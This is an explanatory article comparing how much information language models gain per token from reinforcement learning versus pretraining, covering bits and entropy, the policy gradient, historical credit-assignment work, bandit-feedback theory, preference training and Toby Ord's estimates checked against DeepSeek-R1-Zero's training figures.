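# Information efficiency of reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

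## How language models learn from text and from reward, and how bits measure it

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a short word or part of a word). In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers to tasks and receives a reward when they succeed. Pretraining supplied most of the progress between 2018 and 2023. Since then, developers have used large amounts of RL to produce models that reason through hard mathematics and software problems.

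Information efficiency is the amount of learning signal a model gets per token it processes, or per unit of computation. In pretraining, the model gets a learning signal from every token of text. In RL, it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a single reward. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, centres on this contrast.

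### Learning from text

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn text into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. For next-token prediction, the loss at each position is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This loss is 0 when p is 1 and rises by 1 each time p halves.

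Take the sentence "Rain fell on the roof", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Text so far | True next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | fell | 1/16 | 4 |
| Rain fell | on | 1/4 | 2 |
| Rain fell on | the | 1/2 | 1 |
| Rain fell on the | roof | 1/32 | 5 |

The four losses sum to 12 bits, an average of 3 bits per prediction. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1/4,096, or 2⁻¹², so the summed loss is also −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the whole continuation.

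The training software then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that lowers the loss fastest. One small step along it might raise the probability of "roof" from 1/32 to 1/16 and cut that position's loss from 5 bits to 4. The gradient pushes up the score of the true token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the model had given most of the probability to "town", the gradient pushes "town" down the most. Because the text already exists, the model can make its predictions for all positions in one pass, without having to generate text first.

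Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on a smaller set of chosen examples.

### Learning from reward

RL on language models mostly uses tasks that a program can check. Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of all multiples of 3 up to 40. The model writes out its reasoning one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities, and finishes with an answer. A checker compares that answer with 273 and returns a reward of 1 or 0. For a coding task, the checker runs unit tests, which are short programs that test whether code behaves as it should, and returns 1 if they all pass. In both cases, the checker ignores the reasoning. One complete attempt, from prompt to reward, is called an episode (or rollout).

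The usual way to turn that reward into a change of weights is the policy gradient. "Policy" is RL's word for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. For one episode the update is

g = (r − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the t-th token the model wrote, π is the probability the model gave it, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, r is the reward and b is a baseline, meaning the reward one would expect from a typical attempt. The difference r − b is the advantage. Training adds a small multiple of g to the weights, so tokens from better-than-average episodes become more likely and tokens from worse ones less likely.

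The baseline often comes from the model's other attempts at the same problem. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of how few weights fine-tuning needs to change, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines sampled several answers per problem and subtracted the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. They sampled 32 answers per problem on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. If 8 of the 32 are right, the mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 32 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

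Every token in the episode receives a gradient, but the same score scales all of them. If an attempt first miscounts the multiples of 3, then notices, recounts and arrives at 273, the miscount gets the same +0.75 as the recount. If an attempt has a dozen correct lines and one slip at the end, every line gets −0.25. Correct steps appear more often in successful attempts, so training does separate useful tokens from useless ones, but only over many episodes. Lu (2025), in *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, compares this with a variant that gives each token its own advantage, which could carry more information but needs a method for deciding which steps earned the credit.

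The policy gradient formula above becomes the pretraining update when the advantage is 1 and the text was written by people. Pretraining text comes from outside the model, so the text itself corrects the model's predictions. In RL, the model samples the text from its own probabilities, and ∇ log π averages to exactly zero over such text. With a constant advantage, the updates would therefore cancel on average, so anything the model learns about the task from an episode has to come through the reward.

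These episodes also take a lot of computing time to produce. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, which Thinking Machines counts as 5.3 million episodes. The model writes each attempt token by token, and for long sequences writing is much slower than reading because the speed of the hardware's memory limits it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this as a second penalty on top of the scarce verdicts.

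### Counting information in bits

The two kinds of feedback can be compared by measuring both in bits, a unit from the founding paper of information theory, Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

Suppose a friend picks a whole number from 1 to 8 at random. The answer to "Is it above 4?" provides one bit of information and leaves four candidates. A second question that halves the candidates leaves two, and a third leaves one. Telling someone the number directly therefore provides 3 bits, which is log₂ 8.

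Rarer outcomes are more informative. The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, which equals −log₂ p. The pretraining loss is therefore the surprisal of the true token under the model's probabilities, and the losses in the table above are already in bits.

Now let the friend keep the number secret and answer only "right" or "wrong" to a single guess. "Right" has probability 1/8 and carries 3 bits, since it settles the matter. "Wrong" has probability 7/8 and carries log₂(8/7), about 0.19 bits, since it strikes out just one candidate. Weighted by how often each occurs, the verdict is worth

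1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits.

This average surprisal is the entropy of the verdict. In general, the entropy of an uncertain outcome is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over its possible values. According to the course slides *ORIE 4742*, entropy never exceeds log₂ of the number of possible values, and reaches that maximum only when all the values are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit on average, and less unless the model is equally likely to pass or fail.

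Repeated guessing eventually recovers the full 3 bits, but in uneven amounts. If the first two guesses miss and the third hits, the three guesses yield 0.193, 0.222 and 2.585 bits. The same arithmetic applies to the submarine game in *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025), where a player searches a grid of 16 cells and identifying the right position takes 4 bits of information. Each miss yields a fraction of a bit, and the hit yields the rest.

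The gap between the two kinds of feedback grows with the number of options. With two options, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the answer, so both kinds provide 1 bit. With 64, being told the answer provides 6 bits, and being told whether one guess is right provides about 0.12.

A personal blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, turned the guessing game into a training experiment, with 60 runs across three learning methods. The task was to memorise a random value between 1 and N. The post predicted that a learner shown the value would need a fixed number of episodes regardless of N, while a learner told only "right" or "wrong" would need a number proportional to N, and it reports that the results agreed. This is a toy task, but it shows that 1 bit is only an upper limit on the information in each verdict. If every verdict provided a full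 bit, about log₂ N episodes would be enough. Blind guesses yield far less than that when N is large, so the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to N.

### Information about what?

Entropy measures uncertainty in the feedback. The more relevant quantity for learning is mutual information, which measures how much the feedback reveals about something else, such as the correct answer. It is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable after learning the value of another. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define it as the information one variable provides about the other, and the amount is the same in both directions.

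In the guessing game, uncertainty about the number starts at 3 bits. If the friend says "right", it falls to zero. If the friend says "wrong", which happens 7/8 of the time, seven candidates remain and the uncertainty is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 2.46 bits. The drop of 0.54 bits is the mutual information between the verdict and the number. It equals the entropy of the verdict because the friend is reliable, so the number and the guess together determine the reply. If the friend sometimes misspoke, part of the verdict's entropy would be noise and the mutual information would be smaller. A unit test that passes or fails at random likewise adds noise to a reward and reduces the information it carries.

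The data-processing inequality says that no computation on a signal can add information about the signal's source. Xie writes in lecture notes for a Duke University course, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". Formally, if X influences Y, and Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. If we copy the friend's "wrong" onto a million cards, or multiply it by a million different numbers, the results together still rule out only one of the eight candidates.

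That last case is close to what happens in RL. An episode can teach the model little even though the policy gradient has an entry for each of the model's billions of weights. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post written in response to a public argument among researchers on this point, gives a short proof for a simple case in which there is a hidden correct answer, the model writes an attempt, and a checker returns 1 or 0.

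1. The update is a computation on the attempt and the reward, so by the data-processing inequality it holds no more information about the answer than those two hold together.
2. The model wrote the attempt using only its current weights, before any feedback, so the attempt by itself adds nothing about the answer. Everything new comes from the reward.
3. The reward has two possible values, so its entropy is at most 1 bit, and so is the information in the update.

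The post compares the gradient to a long, complicated lever and the reward to a small force on its end. The lever's shape determines which weights move, and the force carries at most 1 bit of information.

The proof is sound for the case it describes, but its second step does not hold if an episode includes text from outside the model, such as a compiler's error message. The attempt then contains information about the task beyond the reward, though an update may not use it. The limit also concerns only the amount of information, so a bit about a common mistake counts the same as a bit about an obscure one.

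### Reading a plot with a logarithmic compute axis

Training runs differ in compute by factors of thousands or millions, so researchers usually plot performance against compute on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances along it stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight rising line on such a plot has the form

score = a + s × log₁₀(compute)

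where s, the slope, is the gain from each tenfold increase. If s is 10 percentage points, going from 30% to 60% takes 1,000 times the compute.

Straight lines on charts with a logarithmic x-axis make progress look better than it is. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, points out that such lines show costs rising exponentially for steady gains. Its example is a chart of early results for OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. The high-compute o3 appeared only moderately to the right of its predecessor o1, but it used more than 1,000 times the compute of o1's cheapest setting and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. Percentage scores also follow an S-curve, which looks straight only between roughly 20% and 80%.

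One training method can be worse than another in two ways on such a plot. It may need a constant factor more compute to reach any given score. If that factor is 1,000, its line has the same slope but sits three powers of ten further to the right. Or its line may have a lower slope, so that the factor grows as the score rises. The table shows how much each method's compute has to grow from its own starting point.

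| Further gain in score | Reference method | Same slope, line 1,000 times to the right | Half the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10× | 10× | 100× |
| 20 points | 100× | 100× | 10,000× |
| 30 points | 1,000× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

If compute for the reference method grows by some factor, compute for a method with half the slope must grow by the square of that factor to produce the same gain. At a third of the slope, it must grow by the cube. When the two methods are RL and pretraining, the exchange rate is the factor by which RL compute must grow to match the gain from a given growth in pretraining compute.

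Falling computing costs can offset even a large constant factor. Forethought estimates, from figures by the research group Epoch AI, that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together cut the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 1,000 would be offset in about five years. A lower slope is harder to offset, because the gap reopens with each further gain.

If RL gave a model a thousandth of the information that pretraining does per unit of compute at every stage of training, and nothing else differed, its line would move sideways and keep its slope. The slope would fall only if the shortfall widened as training grew. That could happen, for instance, if episodes got longer as the tasks got harder while each still ended in a single pass or fail.

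## Scarce feedback in reinforcement learning before reasoning models (1961 to 2023)

Long before language models existed, researchers worried about how little a program can learn from a single outcome. Marvin Minsky's 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* described the "credit-assignment" problem. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions before it finds out whether it won. Minsky asked whether, if a win followed a million decisions, each could take a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the decisions were largely independent, and that machines built that way were weak problem-solvers. He also quoted his colleague Allen Newell, who found it "extremely doubtful whether there is enough information in 'win, lose, or draw'" for a program to learn anything in the time available.

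Minsky's cautionary example was a system by R. M. Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction computer programs. It generated a program at random, ran it, and after a success made each of that program's instructions more likely to appear again. On very simple tasks, this took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance. Minsky attributed this to the system misassigning credit by rewarding instructions individually, when they do useful work only in groups.

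Minsky preferred the approach of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned during the game. After each move, it compared its quick evaluation of the position with the evaluation it got by looking several moves ahead, and it learned from the difference. He also recommended rewarding subgoals and training on problems of gradually rising difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, still listed learning from delayed reinforcement among the field's central issues.

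### Hinton's count of constraints and LeCun's cake

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) approached the scarcity of feedback by considering how much information each training example provides. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, they trained a network with about 1.7 million weights on images of handwritten digits. They pointed out that a network trained only to name the digit gets just enough bits from each image to specify its label, while a network that also models the image gets enough bits to specify all 784 pixels. With ten possible digits, a label holds at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The 60,000 labels in the training set therefore hold at most about 200,000 bits, far fewer than one per weight.

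Hinton applied similar arithmetic to the brain in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit, which LeCun (2017) quotes in *A Path to AI*. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so "we have a lot more parameters than data". One constraint per synapse would require 10⁵ constraints every second, which Hinton thought only perception could provide. He concluded that the brain must do a great deal of unsupervised learning, meaning learning from raw input without labels. He did not mention reward, but the same arithmetic applies to it. A person who received one bit of reward every second would collect 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, a hundred-thousandth of what the argument requires.

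The weak point of the count is its assumption that a learner needs about one constraint per connection. Evolution may fix much of the brain's wiring, and a large network can work well with many of its weights poorly determined. The argument is therefore more useful for ranking sources of information than for estimating how much information a learner needs.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the ranking its best-known form at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference. In his comparison, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records it, unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake of intelligence, supervised learning is the icing, and "the cherry on the cake is reinforcement learning". His slides from January 2017 attach these figures:

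| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | A single reward, given once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits |

By October 2019, LeCun (2019) had renamed the bulk of the cake in his analogy "self-supervised" learning, a term that now covers pretraining on text. He had kept his wording for reinforcement learning.

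LeCun's slides carry the heading "Not a jab at RL", although people often repeat the cake analogy as a dismissal of RL. In *Predictive Learning*, the abstract for his 2016 NIPS talk, he complained mainly about the field's dependence on human labels, and he expected predictive models to become a necessary part of RL. He also warned that the millions of bits in the bottom row were "unreliable". They refer to tasks such as predicting the next frames of a video, where much of the detail is noise or irrelevant to anything the machine will need to do. The figures therefore measure how much there is to predict, which is an upper limit on how much is useful.

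### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Learning theorists worked out how much right-or-wrong feedback slows learning in a simpler task, sorting inputs into k categories. In the full-information version, the learner guesses a label and then sees the correct one. In the bandit version, the learner is told only whether the guess was right. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the lever he pulled.

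In online classification, a learner guesses one of k labels for each input, and an adversary chooses the order of the inputs. One rule in a known set labels every input correctly. Earlier work had shown that a learner who sees the correct labels can keep its mistakes to at most L, the Littlestone dimension, which measures how rich the set of rules is. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that a learner who is told only whether each guess was right can keep its mistakes to 4k ln k × L. Their algorithm tracks a measure of the remaining rules that starts at k²ᴸ and cannot fall below 1. Each wrong guess reduces the measure by at least a fraction 1/(2k), so the learner can make at most 2k × ln(k²ᴸ) = 4k ln k × L wrong guesses.

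The factor between the two bounds is 4k ln k. The factor between the best possible learners is at most twice that, and for the hardest sets of rules it is at least (k − 1)/2. One such case is memorising a table of 100 inputs, each with an arbitrary label out of 64. A learner that sees the labels makes at most 100 mistakes, one per input. A learner told only whether each guess is right can make as many as 6,300 by trying the labels one after another, and by the lower bound no method can guarantee fewer than 3,150.

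The penalty is smaller when there are few candidate rules. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, studied a learner that makes T guesses among K labels. They measured its regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule in the set. With N candidate rules, the lowest achievable regret is about the smaller of N + √T and √(KT log N), leaving aside logarithmic factors. For a million guesses among 10,000 labels, √T is 1,000 and √(KT) is 100,000. With only 1,000 candidate rules, the regret is therefore around 2,000, close to that of a learner given full labels. With millions of rules, the regret is larger than with full labels by the whole factor of √K, here 100. A small set of rules helps because feedback on one input is also evidence about which rule to trust on the others.

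Theorists have since worked out how many examples a learner needs when inputs arrive at random. Blind guessing, as in the earlier memorisation experiment, uses about K examples to find one correct label. In *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026) improve on this with an algorithm that learns to halve the list of plausible labels, then guesses only within the shorter list and halves it again. They prove that the number of examples needed grows with the number of alternatives that remain plausible, summed over the inputs, and that no algorithm can do much better.

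Feedback can cover several guesses at once. *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) lets the learner ask whether the true label belongs to a chosen group. As in the number-guessing game, a question that splits the remaining candidates evenly gives one bit, so six questions can identify one label among 64, while guessing one label at a time can take 63.

A language model in RL resembles the learner that guesses one label at a time, since the checker judges one complete answer. These bounds describe a learner that starts with no idea which labels are likely, but a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a small number of answers. If the factor of k applied in full, RL would be hopeless, because k would be the number of possible answers, which is astronomical even for answers ten tokens long.

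Other researchers have tried to measure information in RL problems with many steps. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) takes the reward an agent expects to lose compared with a good benchmark, squares it, and divides by the bits the agent gains about a chosen learning target. A low ratio means the agent gives up little reward for what it learns, and a well-chosen target leaves out facts about the world that would never change what the agent does. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) defines a measure of the task itself, the mutual information between an agent's total reward and its parameters. If half of all parameter settings always win and the other half always lose, seeing the reward reveals one bit about the parameters. The reward reveals nothing if every setting scores zero, or if every setting wins half the time by luck, even though the reward then varies just as much as in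 the first case. A variant replaces total reward with a yes-or-no variable for whether the behaviour was optimal, which caps the measure at 1 bit.

### What learning from random play cost

The most famous RL systems of the 2010s began with random actions and used enormous amounts of practice. DeepMind's Atari agent, DQN, learned 49 video games from the screen image and the score. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2015 that it trained on 50 million frames of each game, equivalent to about 38 days of continuous play. A professional tester practised each game for about two hours, so DQN had roughly 450 times as much practice. It reached more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the 49 games.

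DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and reach a key before earning any points. Random play almost never gets that far, so the agent had no reward to learn from. Human players also start with knowledge that DQN lacked, such as what keys and ladders are for, so the factor of 450 reflects different starting points as well as different ways of learning.

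AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, started from random play and knew only the rules. David Silver and colleagues reported that it played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Each game had one winner, so the results of all 4.9 million games contain at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. It would be surprising if AlphaGo Zero had become that strong by learning from those results alone.

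### Remedies

Most methods that made RL practical either supplement the final reward with another source of information or make better use of what the agent observes along the way.

**Reward shaping** pays the agent for intermediate progress. It is easy to do badly. In a 1998 experiment, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out a safe form the following year. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), for example minus the distance to the goal, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra

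γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount RL applies to later rewards. With γ equal to 1, a circle that returns to its start earns exactly zero, because every gain on the way out cancels on the way back. Ng and his co-authors proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best. The extra information comes from the designer, who has to know in advance what progress looks like.

**Value functions** let the agent estimate progress for itself, as Samuel's checkers program did. The value V(s) of a state is the reward the agent expects to collect from there on. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with a newer one:

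error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then moves V(s) a little way towards r + γV(s′). Suppose a program puts its chance of winning at 0.5 before a move and at 0.8 afterwards. With no reward yet and γ equal to 1, the error is +0.3, and the program can credit the move immediately. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon used this method in the 1990s and reached the level of the best human backgammon players after about 1.5 million games against itself. The next state comes from the environment, so a value function learns from how states lead to one another as well as from the reward. Early estimates are guesses, though, so an agent can spend a long time learning from its own errors.

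**Hindsight experience replay**, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by changing the goal. If a robot arm has to push a puck to point A but pushes it to point B, the method also trains on the attempt as if B had been the goal.

1. The arm pushes the puck, which stops at point B, and the reward records a failure.
2. The software stores the attempt and then stores a copy in which the goal is B.
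3. In the copy the same movements are a success, so the reward changes accordingly.
4. The agent trains on both versions. Because it receives the goal as an input, what it learns about reaching B helps it to reach A.

Hindsight Experience Replay tested the idea on a puzzle in which the agent flips one binary digit at a time until a row of them matches a target. Ordinary training solved rows of up to 13 digits, while training with hindsight replay solved rows of up to 50, which have about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. In the puck task, the record of each attempt already included where the puck stopped, but the pass-or-fail reward did not use that information. The method suits tasks in which any outcome could have been the goal. It is less useful in mathematics, because a flawed proof does not usually prove something else.

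**Auxiliary prediction tasks** apply LeCun's argument directly to RL. In 2016 Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained one network to earn reward and also do extra tasks, such as predicting whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero, and finding actions that changed parts of the screen. These tasks shaped the same internal features the agent used to play, so it could learn even when it scored nothing. On a set of three-dimensional maze games, it learned ten times faster on average. EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned to predict future states and used those predictions to search ahead, came close to DQN's Atari results with 500 times less play. Since the games and their scores were the same, this is good evidence that much of DQN's need for data came from its method.

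**Imitation** gives the learner the right answer instead of a verdict on its own. The original AlphaGo was first trained to predict the moves of strong human players in about 30 million recorded positions, and it learned to match them 57% of the time. This is the next-token objective applied to moves, and a move on a 361-point board can carry up to 8.5 bits. Small errors can build up, though, because one mistake can take the learner into a position no expert would have reached, where it has no example to follow. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that in the worst case the total loss grows with the square of the episode's length. Imitation alone also doesn't teach a learner to beat its teachers. Silver's team trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games, and it predicted professional moves better than the self-taught version but lost to it.

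**Self-play** supplies an opponent of equal strength, which keeps the chance of winning near one half. AlphaGo Zero combined self-play with search. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations and recorded how often the search chose each possible move. After the game, the network trained to predict both the winner and those choices, so each position provided a detailed target in addition to the result shared by the whole game. The search could produce these targets because the program had an exact copy of the rules, but few tasks outside games come with a perfect simulator. In principle the rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaGo Zero lacked computation rather than information, and it did not have to learn everything from 600 kilobytes of game results.

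### Training chatbots on preferences

Language models raised a different problem, because no program can check whether a letter is polite or a summary is helpful. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had found a way around this in 2017. They showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked better. They then trained a second network (a reward model) to predict the person's choices and used its predictions as the reward. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. Each choice between two clips carries at most 1 bit, so the person supplied at most about 900 bits.

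OpenAI applied the method to language in InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on answers written by people. They then had people rank several answers to the same prompt, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used RL to make highly scored answers more likely. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of them holds at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Its six pairwise comparisons hold less than six bits because they are not independent.

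Disagreement between people reduced the useful information further. Two of OpenAI's labellers agreed about 73% of the time when comparing a pair of answers. If either answer is equally likely to win, one labeller's choice then gives only about 0.16 bits of information about another's. The reward model could score any number of new answers, but by the data-processing inequality its scores could not add information about people's preferences beyond what was in the rankings and its pretraining.

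This stage used little compute despite the scarce feedback. Ouyang and colleagues report that RL on their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, the model they started from. Even if RL was very inefficient, it added less than 2% to the pretraining compute.

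## How many bits one token of training yields (September 2025)

RL's scarce feedback began to matter more after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and developers came to rely on RL for much of their progress. A year later Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated how many bits pretraining and RL each provide per token. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concludes that an hour of RL offers a model only between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

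### Bits per token in pretraining

Ord starts with an untrained model. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of that size takes about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000 is 15.6 and log₂ 100,000 is 16.6).

The number of bits per token falls quickly during training. A model that has learned only how common each token is needs about 11 bits to encode the next one. After trillions of tokens, it can also predict much of what comes next from the preceding text, so each new token provides only a few bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of training.

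These 3 bits are the model's loss, some of which no amount of training can remove. For example, a model can't predict which surname a novelist will pick for a minor character. The surname is information about that novel, but it has little to do with language or the world in general. So 3 bits per token is an upper limit on what the model can usefully learn, just as 1 bit is the limit for a pass-or-fail reward.

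### Bits per token in reinforcement learning

A pass-or-fail episode provides at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. The number of bits per token therefore depends on episode length. AI companies rarely publish this, so Ord used what was known about DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero. Its chains of reasoning ran to 32,000 tokens. On the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, the first release used about 12,000 tokens per problem and the May 2025 release about 23,000. Ord assumed 10,000 tokens per episode as a cautious round number, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token.

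Ord's second case is the agent, a model that works through a long task such as fixing a software project. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 read and write a total of about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guessed that o3 wrote about 1 million of the tokens. On that estimate, training on such tasks would yield at most 1 bit per million tokens written.

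| Training | Most bits per token | Shortfall against 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, untrained model | 16 | none |
| Pretraining, most of the run | 3 | none |
| RL, episodes of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| RL, episodes of 1 million tokens | 0.000001 | 3 million times |

The larger ratio is three times the top of Ord's range, which he gives only to the nearest power of ten. The smaller one is almost exactly in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. He does not derive the bottom of the range. At 3 bits per token, a factor of 1,000 corresponds to episodes of about 330 tokens, the length of a short worked answer. Ord notes that models train on shorter chains, which yield more per token, before they train on long ones.

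He also expected the gap to widen. METR had found at the time that the length of task models could complete was doubling every seven months, and models generate more tokens on longer tasks before each result. He quoted Steve Newman about training models on month-long tasks: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

### How much can GPT-4 store?

Ord checked the figure of 3 bits against the size of GPT-4. He assumed it had about 10¹² weights and about 10¹³ tokens of training text. Computers often store each weight as a 32-bit number, so the weights take up about 3 × 10¹³ bits, or 3 bits per token. The close match surprised him. He guessed that the model doesn't learn all the information in the text and doesn't use all its storage, and that these two effects roughly cancel.

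OpenAI has not published either of the figures he used for GPT-4. The bigger problem is that 32 bits is the space the file format sets aside for each weight, and training may fill only a small part of it. Two groups of researchers have measured how much it fills.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on short biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer at random, so they could calculate exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained. Models of different sizes and shapes all stored about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding every weight from 32 to 8 bits after training did not reduce this capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

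In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and so can only be memorised. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the weight precision from 16 to 32 bits raised this capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises this work as a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a lower capacity, about 0.78 bits per parameter, in small models trained on random labels.

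At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could store 2 to 4 × 10¹² bits, or 0.2 to 0.4 bits per training token. That is about a tenth of what Ord's check requires, so the match he noticed came from the file format. The match also depended on GPT-4's ratio of parameters to training tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At the capacity they measured, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token.

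The estimate that each token supplies 3 bits still holds because it comes from the loss, but the evidence that a model keeps most of those bits is unsound. If GPT-4 kept 0.3 bits per token in pretraining, and a model kept every bit of its rewards in RL, the ratios would fall from 30,000 and 3 million to 3,000 and 300,000. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they would be about 20 and 2,000.

In the biography experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li had to show the model each fact 1,000 times to reach 2 bits per parameter. Their sample biography has 54 words, and its facts hold about 47 bits. A thousand repetitions is 54,000 words, or more than 1,000 words of training text for each bit stored. Storing a bit usually takes fewer words, because this experiment aimed to fill the model to its limit and the later repetitions added least. With 100 repetitions, the models already stored 1 bit per parameter.

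Ord also makes a weaker claim, which still holds under the lower capacity figures. He argues that models must learn more per token from pretraining than from RL on million-token tasks, unless they learn less than 1 bit per million tokens of pretraining text. At 1 bit per million tokens, GPT-4 would have learned about 10 million bits from all its training text, roughly the text of two novels, and it plainly learned more than that.

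### A tally for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test case because DeepSeek published the details and trained it from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base using only RL. The run's 5.3 million episodes (10,400 steps × 32 questions × 16 attempts) supplied at most 5.3 million bits of reward, or about 670 kilobytes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, those tokens supplied about 44 trillion bits, or 5.5 terabytes, which is 8 million times as much.

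Much of that difference is due to the amount of text. DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that, so the whole run can have produced at most 211 billion tokens. At Ord's figure of 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total would be about 53 billion. According to the paper, the run took 101,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on the base model puts pretraining at about 2.66 million hours on the same chip.

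| | Pretraining the base model | RL for R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 53 billion |
| Most bits supplied | 44 trillion | 5.3 million |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 101,000 |
| Bits per token | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Bits per GPU-hour | 17 million | 53 |

The gap between pretraining and reinforcement learning is 30,000-fold per token and about 300,000-fold per GPU-hour. It is wider per GPU-hour because the model generates tokens much more slowly than it processes existing ones. Both figures fall within Ord's range.

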